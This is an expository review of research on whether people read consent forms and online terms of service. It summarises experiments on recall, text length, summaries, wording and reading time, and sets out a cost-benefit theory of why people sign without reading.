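Asking people what they remember avoids much of the problem of silence. In *Some researchers wear yellow pants, but even fewer participants read consent forms*, Douglas, McGorray and Ewell (2021) put the phrase "some researchers wear yellow pants" into consent forms for in-person experiments and tested whether participants could recall the colour yellow. The phrase places no obligation on signers, so they have no reason to object to it or wonder whether it is enforceable, and the recall question has a correct answer.

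A recall test can give the wrong result. Someone may read the planted sentence and forget it before the question comes, or skip it and guess the right answer. Because the test covers only one sentence, a person who happened to glance at that line can pass even if they skipped the rest of the form.

In the first of three studies, most participants did not read the form thoroughly. This result can't be compared directly with NameDrop's 98%, because the two projects used different kinds of documents and settings and counted misses differently. Some of the gap may come from asking people directly what they remember instead of waiting for them to raise a concern.

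In the second study, participants were more likely to have read the first two sections of the form (on the procedure and the risks) than the later ones (on benefits and on anonymity and confidentiality). Even when the phrase was in an early section, fewer than 70% recalled the colour.

One explanation for the decline is that people start at the top and stop partway, as Xiao and colleagues' eye-tracking suggested for continuous text. Another is that people look for what affects them. Someone about to take part in an experiment has more reason to care about what will happen and whether it will hurt than about how the researchers will store the data. When the most interesting sections also come first, a drop in recall fits both explanations. Researchers could distinguish between them by shuffling the order of the sections, so that some people read about confidentiality first and risks last.

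The decline also affects how to interpret the other tests. A single planted clause measures reading only where it appears. The organ clause was in section 3.3 of NameDrop's terms, under "Payment", so a participant who read the opening carefully and stopped there would count as missing it, just like one who clicked "I agree" after six seconds.

In the third study, Douglas and colleagues had participants read the form either alone or with a researcher in the room. Recall was lower among those who read alone. This supports the suspicion that Rowbotham and colleagues' participants read for so long partly because coordinators sat with them. A researcher's presence may make people feel that they ought to read, or may simply make it awkward to skip to the signature. People who accept terms online are usually alone, so recall of these forms would probably be lower if people read them unsupervised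 on a phone at home.

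## Experiments on the length and wording of online terms

If people skip online terms because they are long, shortening the terms should increase reading. In *Blind Consent* (Plaut and Bartlett, 2011), students most often gave length as their reason for not reading. Several research teams have tested the idea by randomly assigning people to different versions of the same terms. Random assignment shows the effect of changing the text, which the browsing records from software shops could not, because they only showed what people did with the layouts that companies had chosen.

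Shorter terms usually improve understanding, though sometimes by very little, and more people say they have read them in full. Shorter terms do not reliably increase reading time, and it is uncertain whether they lead more people to refuse.

### Two experiments that shortened the terms

Plaut and Bartlett built a music site called PublicDomainMusic.com and invited 257 students at a large public university in the southeastern United States to try it. The students believed they were testing how easy the site was to use. Each registered with a name, email address and password and then had to respond to the terms of use. About half saw the iTunes terms of the time, almost unchanged, in a small scrolling window. The rest saw a bullet-point summary of the main provisions with a link to the full text. The students then answered 14 questions about the terms. Plaut and Bartlett dropped 17 students,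 most of whom had guessed the purpose of the study or entered false details, leaving 240.

The European Commission's study of online shoppers, reported in full in *Study on consumers’ attitudes towards Terms and Conditions (T&Cs)* (Elshout, Elsen and colleagues, 2016), included a similar test on a much larger scale. People in 12 countries ordered a jacket from an invented shop and had to scroll through its terms to continue. Each person saw one of four versions: long and complex (about four pages), short and complex, short and simple, or extremely short and simple. Lawyers at the University of Amsterdam wrote the terms, and the researchers kept the content the same across versions as far as possible. The main analysis covers 9,956 people. It excludes the British participants, whom the researchers analysed separately, and people who spoke no English but would have seen an English-language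 shop.

| | Plaut and Bartlett, full terms | Summary | Elshout and colleagues, longest version | Shortest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time on text | 59 seconds | 55 seconds | 69 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Said they read all of it | not reported | not reported | 10.5% | 26.5% |
| Comprehension score | 57.2% | 69.3% | 43% | 46% |
| Score expected from guessing | 43% | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| Did not accept the terms | 2.7% | 7.8% | 10.9% | 11.1% |

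### Time on text

In the jacket shop, people spent 36 seconds on the shortest terms and 69 seconds on the longest. At 238 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 140 words and 270 words respectively. People who saw the shortest terms therefore probably read fewer words, though they may have read a larger share of the text. A very short text takes little effort to finish, which helps to explain the Commission's most quoted result, that 26.5% of people said they had read all of the shortest terms, against 10.5% for the longest.

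When the terms were shorter, the share who admitted to reading nothing fell only from 24.2% to 19.6%, while the share who said they scanned them fell from 45.7% to 33.5%. So shortening the terms mostly helped people finish reading terms they would have looked at anyway.

People who said they had read all of the long version spent an average of 127 seconds on it, enough to read about 500 words of a four-page text. Elshout and colleagues conclude that such people overestimate how much they read. These self-reports are still somewhat informative, because people who claimed to have read more spent longer on the page.

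It is harder to say how much simpler wording contributed. When the terms were short but complex, 15.0% said they had read them all, compared with 21.8% when the terms were short and simple. But the simple version was also shorter, because plain wording took fewer words, so the difference of nearly seven percentage points combines the effect of wording with a further effect of length.

The students on the music site spent almost the same average time on the summary as on the full terms. But times differed greatly between groups, because Plaut and Bartlett also varied a note that appeared just before the terms. The six notes and two lengths of text made 12 groups of 17 to 27 students. All six notes asked students to read the terms carefully, and five added another message.

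| Message in the note | Average time, full terms | Average time, summary | Score, full terms | Score, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further message | 35 seconds | 45 seconds | 57% | 66% |
| Over 80% of users read the terms carefully | 57 seconds | 52 seconds | 58% | 71% |
| The terms contain important information about your legal rights | 60 seconds | 51 seconds | 53% | 70% |
| The terms are "not the usual yada, yada" | 101 seconds | 64 seconds | 57% | 68% |
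| You can accept, decline or modify the terms | 66 seconds | 51 seconds | 60% | 66% |
| Google owns the site | 27 seconds | 63 seconds | 57% | 73% |

With no further message, the summary raised the average time by only nine seconds. Because a few students stayed much longer than the rest, Plaut and Bartlett analysed the logarithm of the time, which gives extreme stays less weight. They also adjusted for the students' backgrounds and habits. Their estimates imply that the summary multiplied the typical time by about 2.9 (e^1.05), from about 14 seconds with the full terms and the plain note to about 40 seconds. The median student also spent 14 seconds on NameDrop's terms. The average rose much less because the summary also made very long stays rarer.

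Students spent longer on the full terms when they had a reason to expect something new or useful. In the same analysis, the note that the terms were unusual added about 62 seconds, the chance to change them 24 seconds, and the note about legal rights 14 seconds. Neither the claim that most users read the terms nor the mention of Google had a significant effect. Plaut and Bartlett suspect that students did not believe the claim about other users.

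In the three groups whose notes increased reading, the summary lowered the average reading time. The drop was largest for the terms described as unusual, from 101 to 64 seconds. Plaut and Bartlett infer that students who wanted to know the terms used the summary to finish sooner. The regression supports this interpretation for the unusual terms and for the terms that students could change, but not for the note about legal rights, because the typical student in that group spent slightly longer on the summary than on the full text.

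The average time students spent on the summary was between 45 and 64 seconds in all six groups, whichever note they saw. For the full terms, the averages ranged from 27 to 101 seconds. One likely reason is that most students went through the summary once, in a little under a minute, while the time they spent on the full terms depended on how much they cared.

These results come from one visit to one site. Plaut and Bartlett warn that people may pay attention to any unfamiliar presentation, and that the effect could fade as they get used to it. A note that terms are "not the usual yada, yada" would quickly stop drawing attention if every company used it.

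### Getting people to open the terms

Shortening the terms behind a link cannot attract more readers unless people know that the text is short before they click. In another of the Commission's experiments, people ordered jeans from a shop that put its terms behind an optional link. Some saw a note near the link that reading the terms "takes less than five minutes". The terms were the same for everyone, but 19.8% of the people who saw the note opened them, compared with 9.4% of those who did not. People who opened the terms stayed for 38 seconds if they had seen the note and 25 seconds if they had not.

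Endorsements did not have this effect. The access rate was 9.8% with a national consumer organisation's logo indicating that the terms were fair and 9.1% with a European organisation's logo. Elshout and colleagues point out that someone who trusts the endorsement has less need to check the terms.

Doubling the share of people who opened the terms still led to very little reading. Average time on the terms, counting people who saw the link but never clicked it, rose from about 2 seconds to about 7, which is enough to read about 30 words.

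The UK government's business department commissioned the six online experiments in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019). In one, 1,832 people saw a retailer's sign-up page with a button leading to its privacy policy. With ordinary wording, 16% opened the policy. Adding a "5 min read" tag and a sentence giving the same estimate raised this to about 33%. Warning people that this was their last chance to read the policy before signing up raised it to about 23%. Addressing people by name and telling them that they controlled their data raised it to about 20%, but this increase was only weakly significant.

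The higher starting point is probably due in part to money, since the team had told participants that they would answer questions about the material and earn about 10 pence extra for each correct answer. Even so, two-thirds of the people who saw the "5 min read" tag did not open the policy.

Before the trial, the Behavioural Insights Team had wondered whether an estimate of the reading time might put people off. It did not, but both trials tested only a five-minute estimate, and the team left open whether a "15 min read" or "3 hour read" tag would. At 238 words a minute, a person can read about 1,190 words in five minutes. The privacy policies of popular sites averaged 4,191 words in Wagner's 2021 collection, so an accurate tag for one of average length would be "18 min". Most such sites could not promise a five-minute read without cutting their policies.

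It is less clear how much people learned from the policy once they opened it. The group with the "5 min read" tag had the highest access rate but the smallest gain in comprehension, with 14% more correct answers than the group with ordinary wording. The groups that saw the last-chance warning and the personal message gained 20% and 22%. Scores also differed between the groups among the 1,401 people who never opened the policy, although nothing else on the page could have helped them answer. The team suggests that this was chance, or that different wordings led different kinds of people to open the policy, which also changed the mix of people who did not. Either explanation makes the comprehension gains unreliable, whereas the increase in opening was measured directly by counting clicks.

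A site can also show its terms to everyone instead of linking to them, as the European Commission recommends. The Commission's comparison of the two layouts measured logged clicks for the link and self-reported reading for the displayed terms, but one of the British trials used the same outcome for both. The Behavioural Insights Team asked 1,812 people to buy a T-shirt from an invented shop and then answer eight multiple-choice questions about its terms. People who had a link to the terms answered an average of 3.4 questions correctly, compared with 4.3 for people who saw them in a scrolling box. The gain would probably be smaller for ordinary shoppers, because the participants were expecting paid questions.

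### Understanding

In the music-site experiment, length affected comprehension scores more clearly than it affected time. Students who saw the summary answered 69.3% of the questions correctly, against 57.2% for the full terms, or about 9.7 and 8.0 questions out of 14. The quiz had four questions with four options and ten true-or-false questions, so someone who guessed every answer would get about six right. The share of answers that a group really knew can be estimated by removing the lucky guesses:

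share known = (score − score from guessing) ÷ (1 − score from guessing)

This gives about 25% for the full terms and 46% for the summary. The calculation is rough because it assumes that students either knew an answer or guessed blindly, but it suggests that students given the summary knew nearly twice as many answers, though still only about half.

Extra reading time helped students who had the full terms much less. The note that the terms were unusual almost tripled their average time, from 35 to 101 seconds, but their score stayed at 57%. When Plaut and Bartlett compared individuals across all the groups, students who spent longer did score higher, but they may have been more careful already, so the comparison does not show that an extra minute helps people learn much. At normal speed, people read only about 240 words in a minute, and the answer to a question may be anywhere in a long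 contract.

The summary improved quiz scores, but a student who scored well may have known only the main points. The researchers decided which provisions were important enough to include in the summary, and their results do not separate questions about those provisions from questions about the rest.

The Commission's experiment found a much smaller improvement, from 1.30 correct answers out of three with the longest terms to 1.39 with the shortest. With nearly 10,000 participants, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but it was only three percentage points. Both scores are also below the 1.5 that a person would average by tossing a coin. Elshout and colleagues describe 1.5 as the midpoint of the scale and do not compare it with guessing. The most likely reason for the low scores is that many people answered from what they expected a shop's terms to contain, and this shop's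 terms were different.

Another result casts doubt on this quiz. People who shopped at a foreign site, with terms in English, scored higher than people who read terms in their own language (1.41 against 1.28). That gap is larger than the one between the longest and shortest terms. Two of the three questions involved a number of days, and the researchers suggest that numbers stood out in a text that was otherwise hard to follow. The small gain from shortening the terms may therefore reflect how easily people found a number more than how well they understood the contract.

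People's impressions improved more than their scores did. Participants rated the shortest version as clearly easier to understand than the longest (3.48 against 4.02 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and trusted it slightly more. But how difficult people found the terms did not correlate with how many questions they answered correctly, so a shorter text can make people more confident without making them better informed.

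The Behavioural Insights Team tested summaries shown alongside a link to the full terms. In the T-shirt trial, one group saw four key terms with icons above the tickbox, and another saw them as short questions and answers. Both groups answered about 4.6 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 3.4 for people who had only the link.

The team worried that people who saw the key terms would ignore everything else, so it scored the questions about the four key terms separately from the others. The two summary groups did 81% better than the link-only group on the key terms. On the remaining terms, they did no worse, and the question-and-answer group did 8% better. Showing the full terms in a scrolling box was less effective than a summary for the key terms, but people who saw the box did 15% better than the link-only group on the remaining terms.

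In another of the team's trials, a summary table improved understanding of the terms it listed but, as the team had feared, worsened understanding of the others. People may have treated the table as complete and stopped reading. The T-shirt result shows that summaries do not always have this effect, but because they can, a higher overall score after adding one is not enough to show that people understand the whole document better. A tester would also have to ask about the terms the summary left out.

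The benefit of a summary also depends on what people would otherwise see. For a trial with 1,867 people, the team built a price-comparison site for pet insurance that already showed the main points of its privacy policy in a paragraph. Presenting those points with icons added only about 0.2 correct answers, whereas the icon summary in the T-shirt trial had added about 1.2. Most of the earlier gain therefore probably came from showing the key terms on the page, with the icons themselves adding little.

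The same trial tested short explanations that popped up while people filled in each part of the form. These raised the number of correct answers by 9% but did not lead more people to open the full policy. When people had to click seven headings to see the main points, they scored 4% lower than those shown the plain paragraph, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that seven extra clicks were too much trouble. Xiao and colleagues' eye-tracking results support a similar conclusion, since students who saw only section titles jumped around and skipped much of the text.

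Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, found almost no benefit from simpler notices. They asked an online sample to share very personal information and varied the privacy notice. Rewriting the notice according to recommended practice, or presenting it as a warning label, had little or no effect on what people understood, how much they were willing to share or what rights they expected to have. One possible reason the British trials had different results is that their participants knew they could earn money by learning the terms, and so had a reason to look at them.

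### Refusal

The informed minority theory depends on people refusing bad terms, and the two experiments on shorter terms had conflicting results on refusals. On the music site, 10 of the 129 students who saw the summary refused the terms, compared with 3 of the 111 who saw the full text. A simple comparison gives a p-value of 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance. After adjusting for students' backgrounds and the notes they saw, Plaut and Bartlett obtain 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but they advise caution because so few students refused.

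There is some evidence that these were deliberate refusals. All 13 students who refused said they had read the terms, and students who spent longer on the terms were more likely to refuse. In interviews afterwards, the refusers objected to particular provisions, especially the site's right to share their private information. Quiz scores explained only about 7% of the link between time and refusal, but a person can reject a contract over one unacceptable clause without understanding the rest.

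None of the 38 students who could change the terms refused them. Nine made changes, five of them to stop the site from sharing their information. The site charged for changes, although the students were not real customers. Some people who dislike a clause may therefore accept a contract if they can change it, and a study that counts only refusals would miss their objections.

In the Commission's jacket shop, by contrast, almost the same share of people accepted the longest terms (89.1%) as the shortest (88.9%). About 91% accepted each of the two versions in between. Acceptance is a noisy measure here, because the only way to refuse was to cancel the order. Elshout and colleagues suspect that some people cancelled because they had not realised they had to scroll to the end before continuing.

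The content of the terms is a better explanation for the disagreement. A shorter text can only lead people to refuse if it reveals something they dislike. In the pet-insurance trial, the summary with icons reduced trust in the company and interest in its product, and the Behavioural Insights Team suggests that it made clearer how the company could earn money from people's data. The music site also claimed the right to share personal information. The jacket shop's terms covered things like delivery times and a 14-day right to cancel, which gave even a careful reader little reason to refuse.

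## Experiments on the length and wording of consent forms

Shorter online terms often improved quiz scores without increasing reading time. Consent forms might work differently, because researchers and clinicians need signers to be informed, and a patient may have a serious decision to make. Experiments on consent forms range from internet surveys, where people risk little by agreeing, to medical trials that determine a person's treatment.

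### Time on consent forms

Parfenova, Niftulaeva and Carr (2024) analysed existing data on how long 1,283 participants in communication studies spent on consent forms. They spent an average of 35.4 seconds, enough to read about 140 words. The forms had an average readability grade of 13.5, compared with 11.6 in a collection of forms for medical trials. Neither length nor readability grade predicted how long people spent on a form.

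If people spend about 35 seconds on any form, an average reader reads 28% of a 500-word form and all of a 140-word one. But Parfenova and colleagues compared forms from different studies rather than randomly assigning people to long and short versions of the same form. Studies with unusual procedures may need longer forms and recruit different people, and these differences could hide an effect of length.

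*Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate* reports a smaller online test in which 38 people spent an average of 25.9 seconds on forms of 481 or 554 words, about a fifth of the expected reading time. In the larger study that this test repeated, 36.7% of people whose form included a policy on open data recalled seeing it, as did 34% of people whose form did not. People's memory of the policy was therefore almost no guide to whether it had been on their form, which is a reason to distrust studies that only ask people what they remember reading.

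### Layout, length and wording in online studies

Changing how a consent form looks seems to have little effect on whether people read or understand it. Perrault and Keating (2017), in *Seeking Ways to Inform the Uninformed*, randomly assigned 547 people to one of seven versions of a form that varied in features such as line spacing, bullets, bold type and diagrams. They found no significant differences in reading or comprehension. When they asked what would persuade people to read consent forms, the most common answers were to make them shorter and to highlight the important information.

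Most people don't properly read even very short forms. In an interview with Evans (2019), in *Is ‘Informed Consent’ an Oxymoron?*, Perrault described an earlier study of his that used forms of about 150 to 190 words. About 21% of participants did not read the form at all, 69% skimmed it, and about 10% read it properly. Reading those forms should take 38 to 48 seconds, only slightly longer than the average time Parfenova and colleagues recorded. Most people could finish such a form in roughly the time participants usually spend, so length can't be the only obstacle.

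Holtz, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing comprehension of online informed consent*, tested length and wording separately. They randomly assigned 749 American adults to a standard form, a short form, a form written at a fourth-grade level, a form with special formatting, or one of two interactive forms that put questions between pages of text. Everyone then answered seven questions about the form. People who got the short, simple or specially formatted versions scored no better than those who got the standard form.

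People who saw the interactive forms scored significantly higher than everyone else. The published statistics imply that the version of the form accounted for about 39% of the variation in scores, a very large effect. *Informed Consent for Online Research* (Geier, Adams and colleagues, 2021) had similarly found, in a sample of 576 people, that only a highly interactive form improved comprehension.

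Questions between pages make it harder to click straight through and show people which facts matter. If they resembled the questions in the final quiz, some of the gain came from practice. Splitting a form into pages probably contributes less. Varnhagen, Gushta and colleagues (2005) compared continuous forms with forms divided into pages in *How informed is online informed consent?*, and participants recalled only slightly more from the divided ones.

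Holtz and colleagues told participants that the study was about consent forms, which probably made them more attentive than usual. Even so, only 39.1% said they had read the whole form.

### The START trial

The START trial (Strategic Timing of AntiRetroviral Treatment) asked people with HIV to let chance decide whether they would begin medication early or later. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues used the trial to compare two consent forms at 154 sites in 21 countries (*A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, 2017). They randomly assigned whole sites, 77 to each form, so that staff would not have to switch between the two.

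The standard form had 5,927 words and an expected reading time of 25 minutes. The concise form had 1,821 words, or about 8 minutes of reading, and used simpler sentences, tables and bulleted lists. Concerns from sponsors and ethics committees made it hard to simplify the text, and the readability grade fell only from 10.3 to 9.2.

Right after signing, 4,229 patients, 95% of everyone who signed at those sites, filled in a questionnaire. The main question was how the researchers would decide who started treatment early. One wrong answer was that they would choose what was best for each participant. Patients gave the correct answer, a random method like flipping a coin, 82% of the time with the standard form and 80.2% with the concise form.

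Sites ranged from one participant to more than 300, so a few large sites could sway these raw percentages. After accounting for differences between sites, Grady and colleagues estimated that the concise form raised the share of correct answers by 0.75 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.8 to +5.2. They had decided in advance to treat the concise form as no worse if the interval excluded a loss of more than 7.5 points, which it did. Based on the upper end of the interval, cutting 69% of the words probably improved understanding of randomisation by no more than about five points.

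Patients given the concise form and those given the standard form both gave a median of 13 correct answers to the 16 comprehension questions. Fewer patients called the concise form too long (10.7%, compared with 19.2% for the standard form), but satisfaction with the consent process was the same in both groups.

Whether a site always mailed the form before the visit made more difference than which form it used. At sites that did, 86% of patients understood randomisation, compared with 77.9% at other sites. The gap was 5.8 points after adjustment for other patient and site characteristics. However, sites chose whether to mail the form, and those that did may have explained the study better in other ways. Grady and colleagues recommend further research on sending materials ahead.

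### One stroke trial in three lengths

Ezekiel Emanuel, one of the researchers on the START comparison, later tested much simpler wording in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026). The team started with the form from a real stroke-prevention trial by the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. They made a medium version by removing repetition, simplifying the language, putting the risks in tables and adding timelines of clinic visits. They based a short version on a summary template drafted by the US Food and Drug Administration.

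Researchers randomly assigned 334 healthy American adults to one of three consent forms for a trial and asked them to imagine being a patient considering it. Participants then answered 14 questions about the trial without being able to look back at the form.

| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Expected reading time | 30 minutes | 17 minutes | 6 minutes |
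| Readability grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Named the most common risk of the drug | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Said they read the form carefully | 75.7% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Called the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |

The medium form produced significantly higher comprehension scores than both the long form (p < 0.001) and the short one (p = 0.006). The gap between the long and short forms could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

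These scores measure how much people learn from a text they have to spend time on. Emanuel and colleagues put a timer on every page to encourage full reading and told participants to expect a comprehension test. A patient at home can stop reading a 21-page form after the first page, and the trial does not show whether fewer patients would do so with a 14-page one. About three-quarters of each group said they had read carefully, so even with timers, the shorter forms did not lead more people to report careful reading.

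The ban on turning back may also have put the long form at a disadvantage. Real patients can look up a side effect when someone asks about it, but these participants had to remember it from up to 21 pages.

The medium and short forms had similar readability grades, yet people learned more from the medium form, which was almost three times as long. The short form may have left out or barely mentioned some of the facts in the quiz. Of the people who saw the short form, 14.5% wanted more information about the study's procedures, compared with 2.9% of those who saw the long form. Shortening a form therefore has a downside once it removes details that readers need.

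### A form that arrived by post

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, Matsui, Lie and colleagues (2012) tested whether people choose to read a shorter form when nobody makes them. Working with a long-term genetic study in rural Japan, they randomly assigned 17 small neighbourhoods to a standard form of 11 pages and 10,459 Japanese characters or a short one of 5 pages and 3,602 characters. The forms had the same design and illustrations, and software rated their vocabulary as equally difficult. Residents received the form by post before a health check, with instructions to read it.

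At the health check, a researcher explained the study for five to eight minutes and asked for consent. About 73% of attendees who had received the standard form agreed to take part, as did 72% of those who had received the short one. Those who agreed then reported how much they had read.

| | Standard form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| People who agreed to take part | 163 | 173 |
| Said they had read all of it | 21.0% | 26.2% |
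| Said they had read at least half | 46.6% | 53.2% |
| Said they had read none of it | 34.6% | 30.8% |

The differences favour the short form but are not statistically significant. For the share of people who read at least half of the form, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 4 percentage points in favour of the standard form to 17 in favour of the short one. The real uncertainty is larger, because people in the same neighbourhood may have similar habits. Matsui and colleagues conclude that length does little to motivate people to read, but their trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

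The two groups also remembered similar amounts. People with the short form did significantly better on one of 12 questions about the study and significantly worse on another. Matsui and colleagues report these scores only for people who said they had read at least half the form, who may differ between the two groups, but say that the results for everyone were very similar. Although the short form had two-thirds less text, 38% of these readers who received it thought it contained more information than necessary, compared with 34% of those who received the standard form.

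Reviews of earlier research suggest that talking to people improves understanding more reliably than rewriting the form. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 interventions tested in randomised trials. According to Grady and colleagues, both this review and an earlier one rated longer discussions among the most promising ways to improve understanding, but only the newer review also favoured modified forms. Grady and colleagues add that most smaller trials of modified forms found no significant improvement. Those trials had between 44 and 317 participants, and most used healthy volunteers in simulated settings.

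### Whether a summary replaces the full form

*How are US institutions implementing the new key information requirement?* explains that revised US federal rules, which took effect in January 2019, require consent forms to begin with a concise summary of key information. *Genomics, Big Data, and Broad Consent* notes that this summary is not meant to replace the required information in the full form.

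Emanuel and colleagues state that participants routinely ignore the full form when a short summary precedes it. They cite Perrault and McCullock's *Concise Consent Forms Appreciated—Still Not Comprehended* (2019), which tested a 71-word consent text for an online study about preventing sexually transmitted diseases. Participants could go straight to the study or first read more about it and its ethics approval, and all 429 went straight to the study.

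None of the 429 people opened the extra information, so the true access rate is probably below 0.7%, about as low as the rates for software licences behind optional links. But Perrault and McCullock did not give a comparison group the full information without the summary, so the study does not show whether those people would have read it. The participants were also joining a low-risk survey, so the result is weak evidence of how patients would treat the full form for a drug trial.

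People who were given the short text were not well informed either, even though it takes only about 18 seconds to read. Evans reports that about a third of participants did not know how long the study would take, 77% could not identify the lead researcher, and 83% did not remember the risks, but only 14% were unaware that their responses would be anonymous.

Yu, Fischhoff and Krishnamurti (2019), in *Implementing a New Common Rule Requirement for Informed Consent*, provide better evidence on whether a summary makes people ignore the rest of a form. They paid 495 people with self-reported asthma to read one of five versions of a form for a drug trial. The original had about 6,000 words, and a concise version had about 2,000. The other three presented the concise text differently. One added a 188-word box at the top, listing the ten statements that other patients had rated most relevant to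 deciding whether to enrol.

Participants then judged whether 80 statements about the trial were true or false. Nine were about facts that patients considered highly relevant, and 42 were about less relevant ones.

| | Original | Concise | Concise with summary box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant facts | 58.6% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| Less relevant facts | 64.0% | 64.7% | 65.1% |

People who saw the summary box scored significantly higher on the highly relevant facts than those who saw the original form. They did not score lower on the less relevant facts, so the box apparently did not draw attention away from the rest of the form. But someone who guessed every answer would score about 50%, so most participants probably learned little from the body of the form in any version. If they would barely have read it anyway, the summary could not have distracted them much.

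The box itself may also have helped less than its significant result suggests. Readers of the concise text with the box scored three points higher on the highly relevant facts than readers of the same text without it, a difference of about a quarter of one answer out of nine. Yu and colleagues tested each version only against the original, so they did not establish that the box improved on the concise form.

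Moving part of a form behind links can make people less likely to remember it. *Randomized study of two different consent procedures on recall* (Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson, Collier and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,437 people in Sweden who were seeking help to drink less. One group saw the whole form on one page, while the other saw the main points and two links to details about personal data, data analysis and how the researchers would report the findings. About 90% of each group agreed to take part, and none of them knew that the researchers were comparing layouts.

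Two months later, 53% of the participants answered questions about what they remembered reading. Those who had seen links reported remembering less about the handling of personal data, including whom to contact with a complaint. The groups did not differ markedly on data analysis and reporting, which were also behind a link. The open data study shows that people often claim to remember things that were never on their form, which could make the difference between the layouts look smaller than it was.

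In one British trial of online terms, a summary table worsened understanding of the terms it left out, so whether a summary does harm may depend on its layout or audience. *Assessing the Usability of a Novel Toolkit* (2025) notes that evidence-based recommendations on summary pages for consent forms are still limited.

### Why the trials disagree

The trials changed different things about the forms and gave people different amounts of help.

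| Comparison | Text removed | Readability grade | Conversation with staff | Change in understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grady and colleagues | 69% | 10.3 to 9.2 | Yes, often an hour or more | None detected |
| Matsui and colleagues | 66% | Similar vocabulary | 5 to 8 minutes | None detected |
| Yu and colleagues, concise form | About 67% | Not reported | None | +3.4 points, not significant |
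| Emanuel and colleagues, medium form | 44% | 10.7 to 6.0 | None | +13.6 points |
| Emanuel and colleagues, short form | 81% | 10.7 to 5.3 | None | +3.6 points, not significant |

Conversation with staff can hide the effect of a form. At 74 of the 154 START sites, staff usually spent an hour or more explaining the study, so patients who skipped the form could still learn about randomisation, and those who misread it could ask questions. Emanuel and colleagues concede that such discussions might remove the differences they found. But Yu and colleagues' participants had no staff to talk to, and the concise form still did not help them significantly, so conversation can't explain every null result.

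The timers probably matter too, because plain wording can only help people understand the sentences they read. Holtz and colleagues let participants move on whenever they liked, and those who saw fourth-grade wording understood no more than those who saw the standard form. Emanuel and colleagues encouraged people to stay on each page, and their medium form, written at a sixth-grade level, raised scores by almost 14 points. The two studies used very different forms, so the comparison is loose.

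Patients and healthy volunteers may also start with different knowledge and motives. About 47% of the START patients had known about their infection for a year or more, and many would already have known something about HIV medication. They scored high with the standard form, which left less room for improvement than in Emanuel and colleagues' study, where 57.3% of the volunteers given the long form understood randomisation. It is harder to predict which group reads more carefully, because a sick patient has more reason to study the risks but may also be worried or willing to trust the doctor.

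Most of the trials changed length and wording together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. The START form became much shorter but only slightly simpler, and the Japanese form became shorter but its vocabulary was just as difficult. Neither form improved understanding. Emanuel and colleagues' medium form was cut by less than half but became almost five grades easier to read, and it also gained tables and timelines. Simpler wording and clearer presentation probably explain its success better than the cut in length, especially since the much shorter version, at nearly the same readability grade, lost most of the gain.

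## Why people sign unread: cost-benefit theory and the reasons people give

Only about one participant in ten properly read Perrault's consent forms of under 200 words, so length cannot be the whole reason people sign without reading. Legal scholars usually give a cost-benefit explanation, in which people expect to gain less from reading than their time is worth. The experiments on length can test predictions from this explanation, and habit and trust are rival explanations.

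### When reading is worth the time

On the cost-benefit account, a person should read a text before signing only if

p × s > c

Here p is the chance that reading would change the person's decision, s is what the person would save by changing it, and c is the cost of the time spent reading, which is the expected number of minutes multiplied by the value of a minute.

Nadia's hiking app has 4,000 words of terms, which would take her 16.8 minutes to read. If she values her free time at $6 an hour, or 10 cents a minute, reading costs her $1.68. Suppose the app is worth $30 more to her than its price, and there is a 2% chance that the terms commit her to a second year at $100. If she found that clause, she would refuse the app, avoiding the $100 but giving up the $30, and so save $70. The expected benefit of reading is 2% of $70, or $1.40, which is less than the $1.68 it costs her, so she does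 better to click "I agree" without reading.

| Situation | Expected benefit | Cost of reading | Worth reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $1.40 | $1.68 | No |
| Same clauses in half the words | $1.40 | $0.84 | Yes |
| The second year costs $150 | $2.40 | $1.68 | Yes |
| She can strike out the clause and keep the app | $2.00 | $1.68 | Yes |
| The second year costs $25, and she cannot change the terms | $0 | $1.68 | No |

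The middle three rows give the theory's main predictions. People should read more when the text is shorter, when more is at stake and when they can change the terms. The last row shows a limit to the first prediction. Nadia would accept a $25 clause to get an app worth $30, so finding the clause would not change her decision, and the terms would not be worth reading even if they were shorter.

Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, gives three reasons why the expected benefit of reading is usually low. The transaction is minor, the terms are unlikely to be unfavourable, and an unfavourable term is unlikely to affect any particular customer. The last reason can be enough on its own. If the $100 charge fell on only one customer in ten, it would cost Nadia $10 on average, and she would still take the app.

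Nadia has to guess p before she reads. If she wrongly believes that such clauses never occur, skipping the terms is still sensible given that belief. The theory can therefore correctly describe how people decide even when their decisions turn out badly.

### The cost of reading every privacy policy

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor estimated what it would cost Americans to read, once a year, the privacy policy of every website they visit. They measured the policies of the 75 most popular sites and took 2,514 words as typical, which takes about 10 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. From audience figures for March 2008, they estimated that the average user visits 1,462 different sites a year.

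1,462 policies × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" estimates that reading the policies of the websites a person visits would take about 244 hours a year. That is about 40 minutes a day, more than half of the 72 minutes a day that people then spent online. The estimate ranges from 181 to 304 hours, depending on the length of the policies and the number of websites. The article's closing discussion gives 201 hours, but its inputs and table of results give 244.

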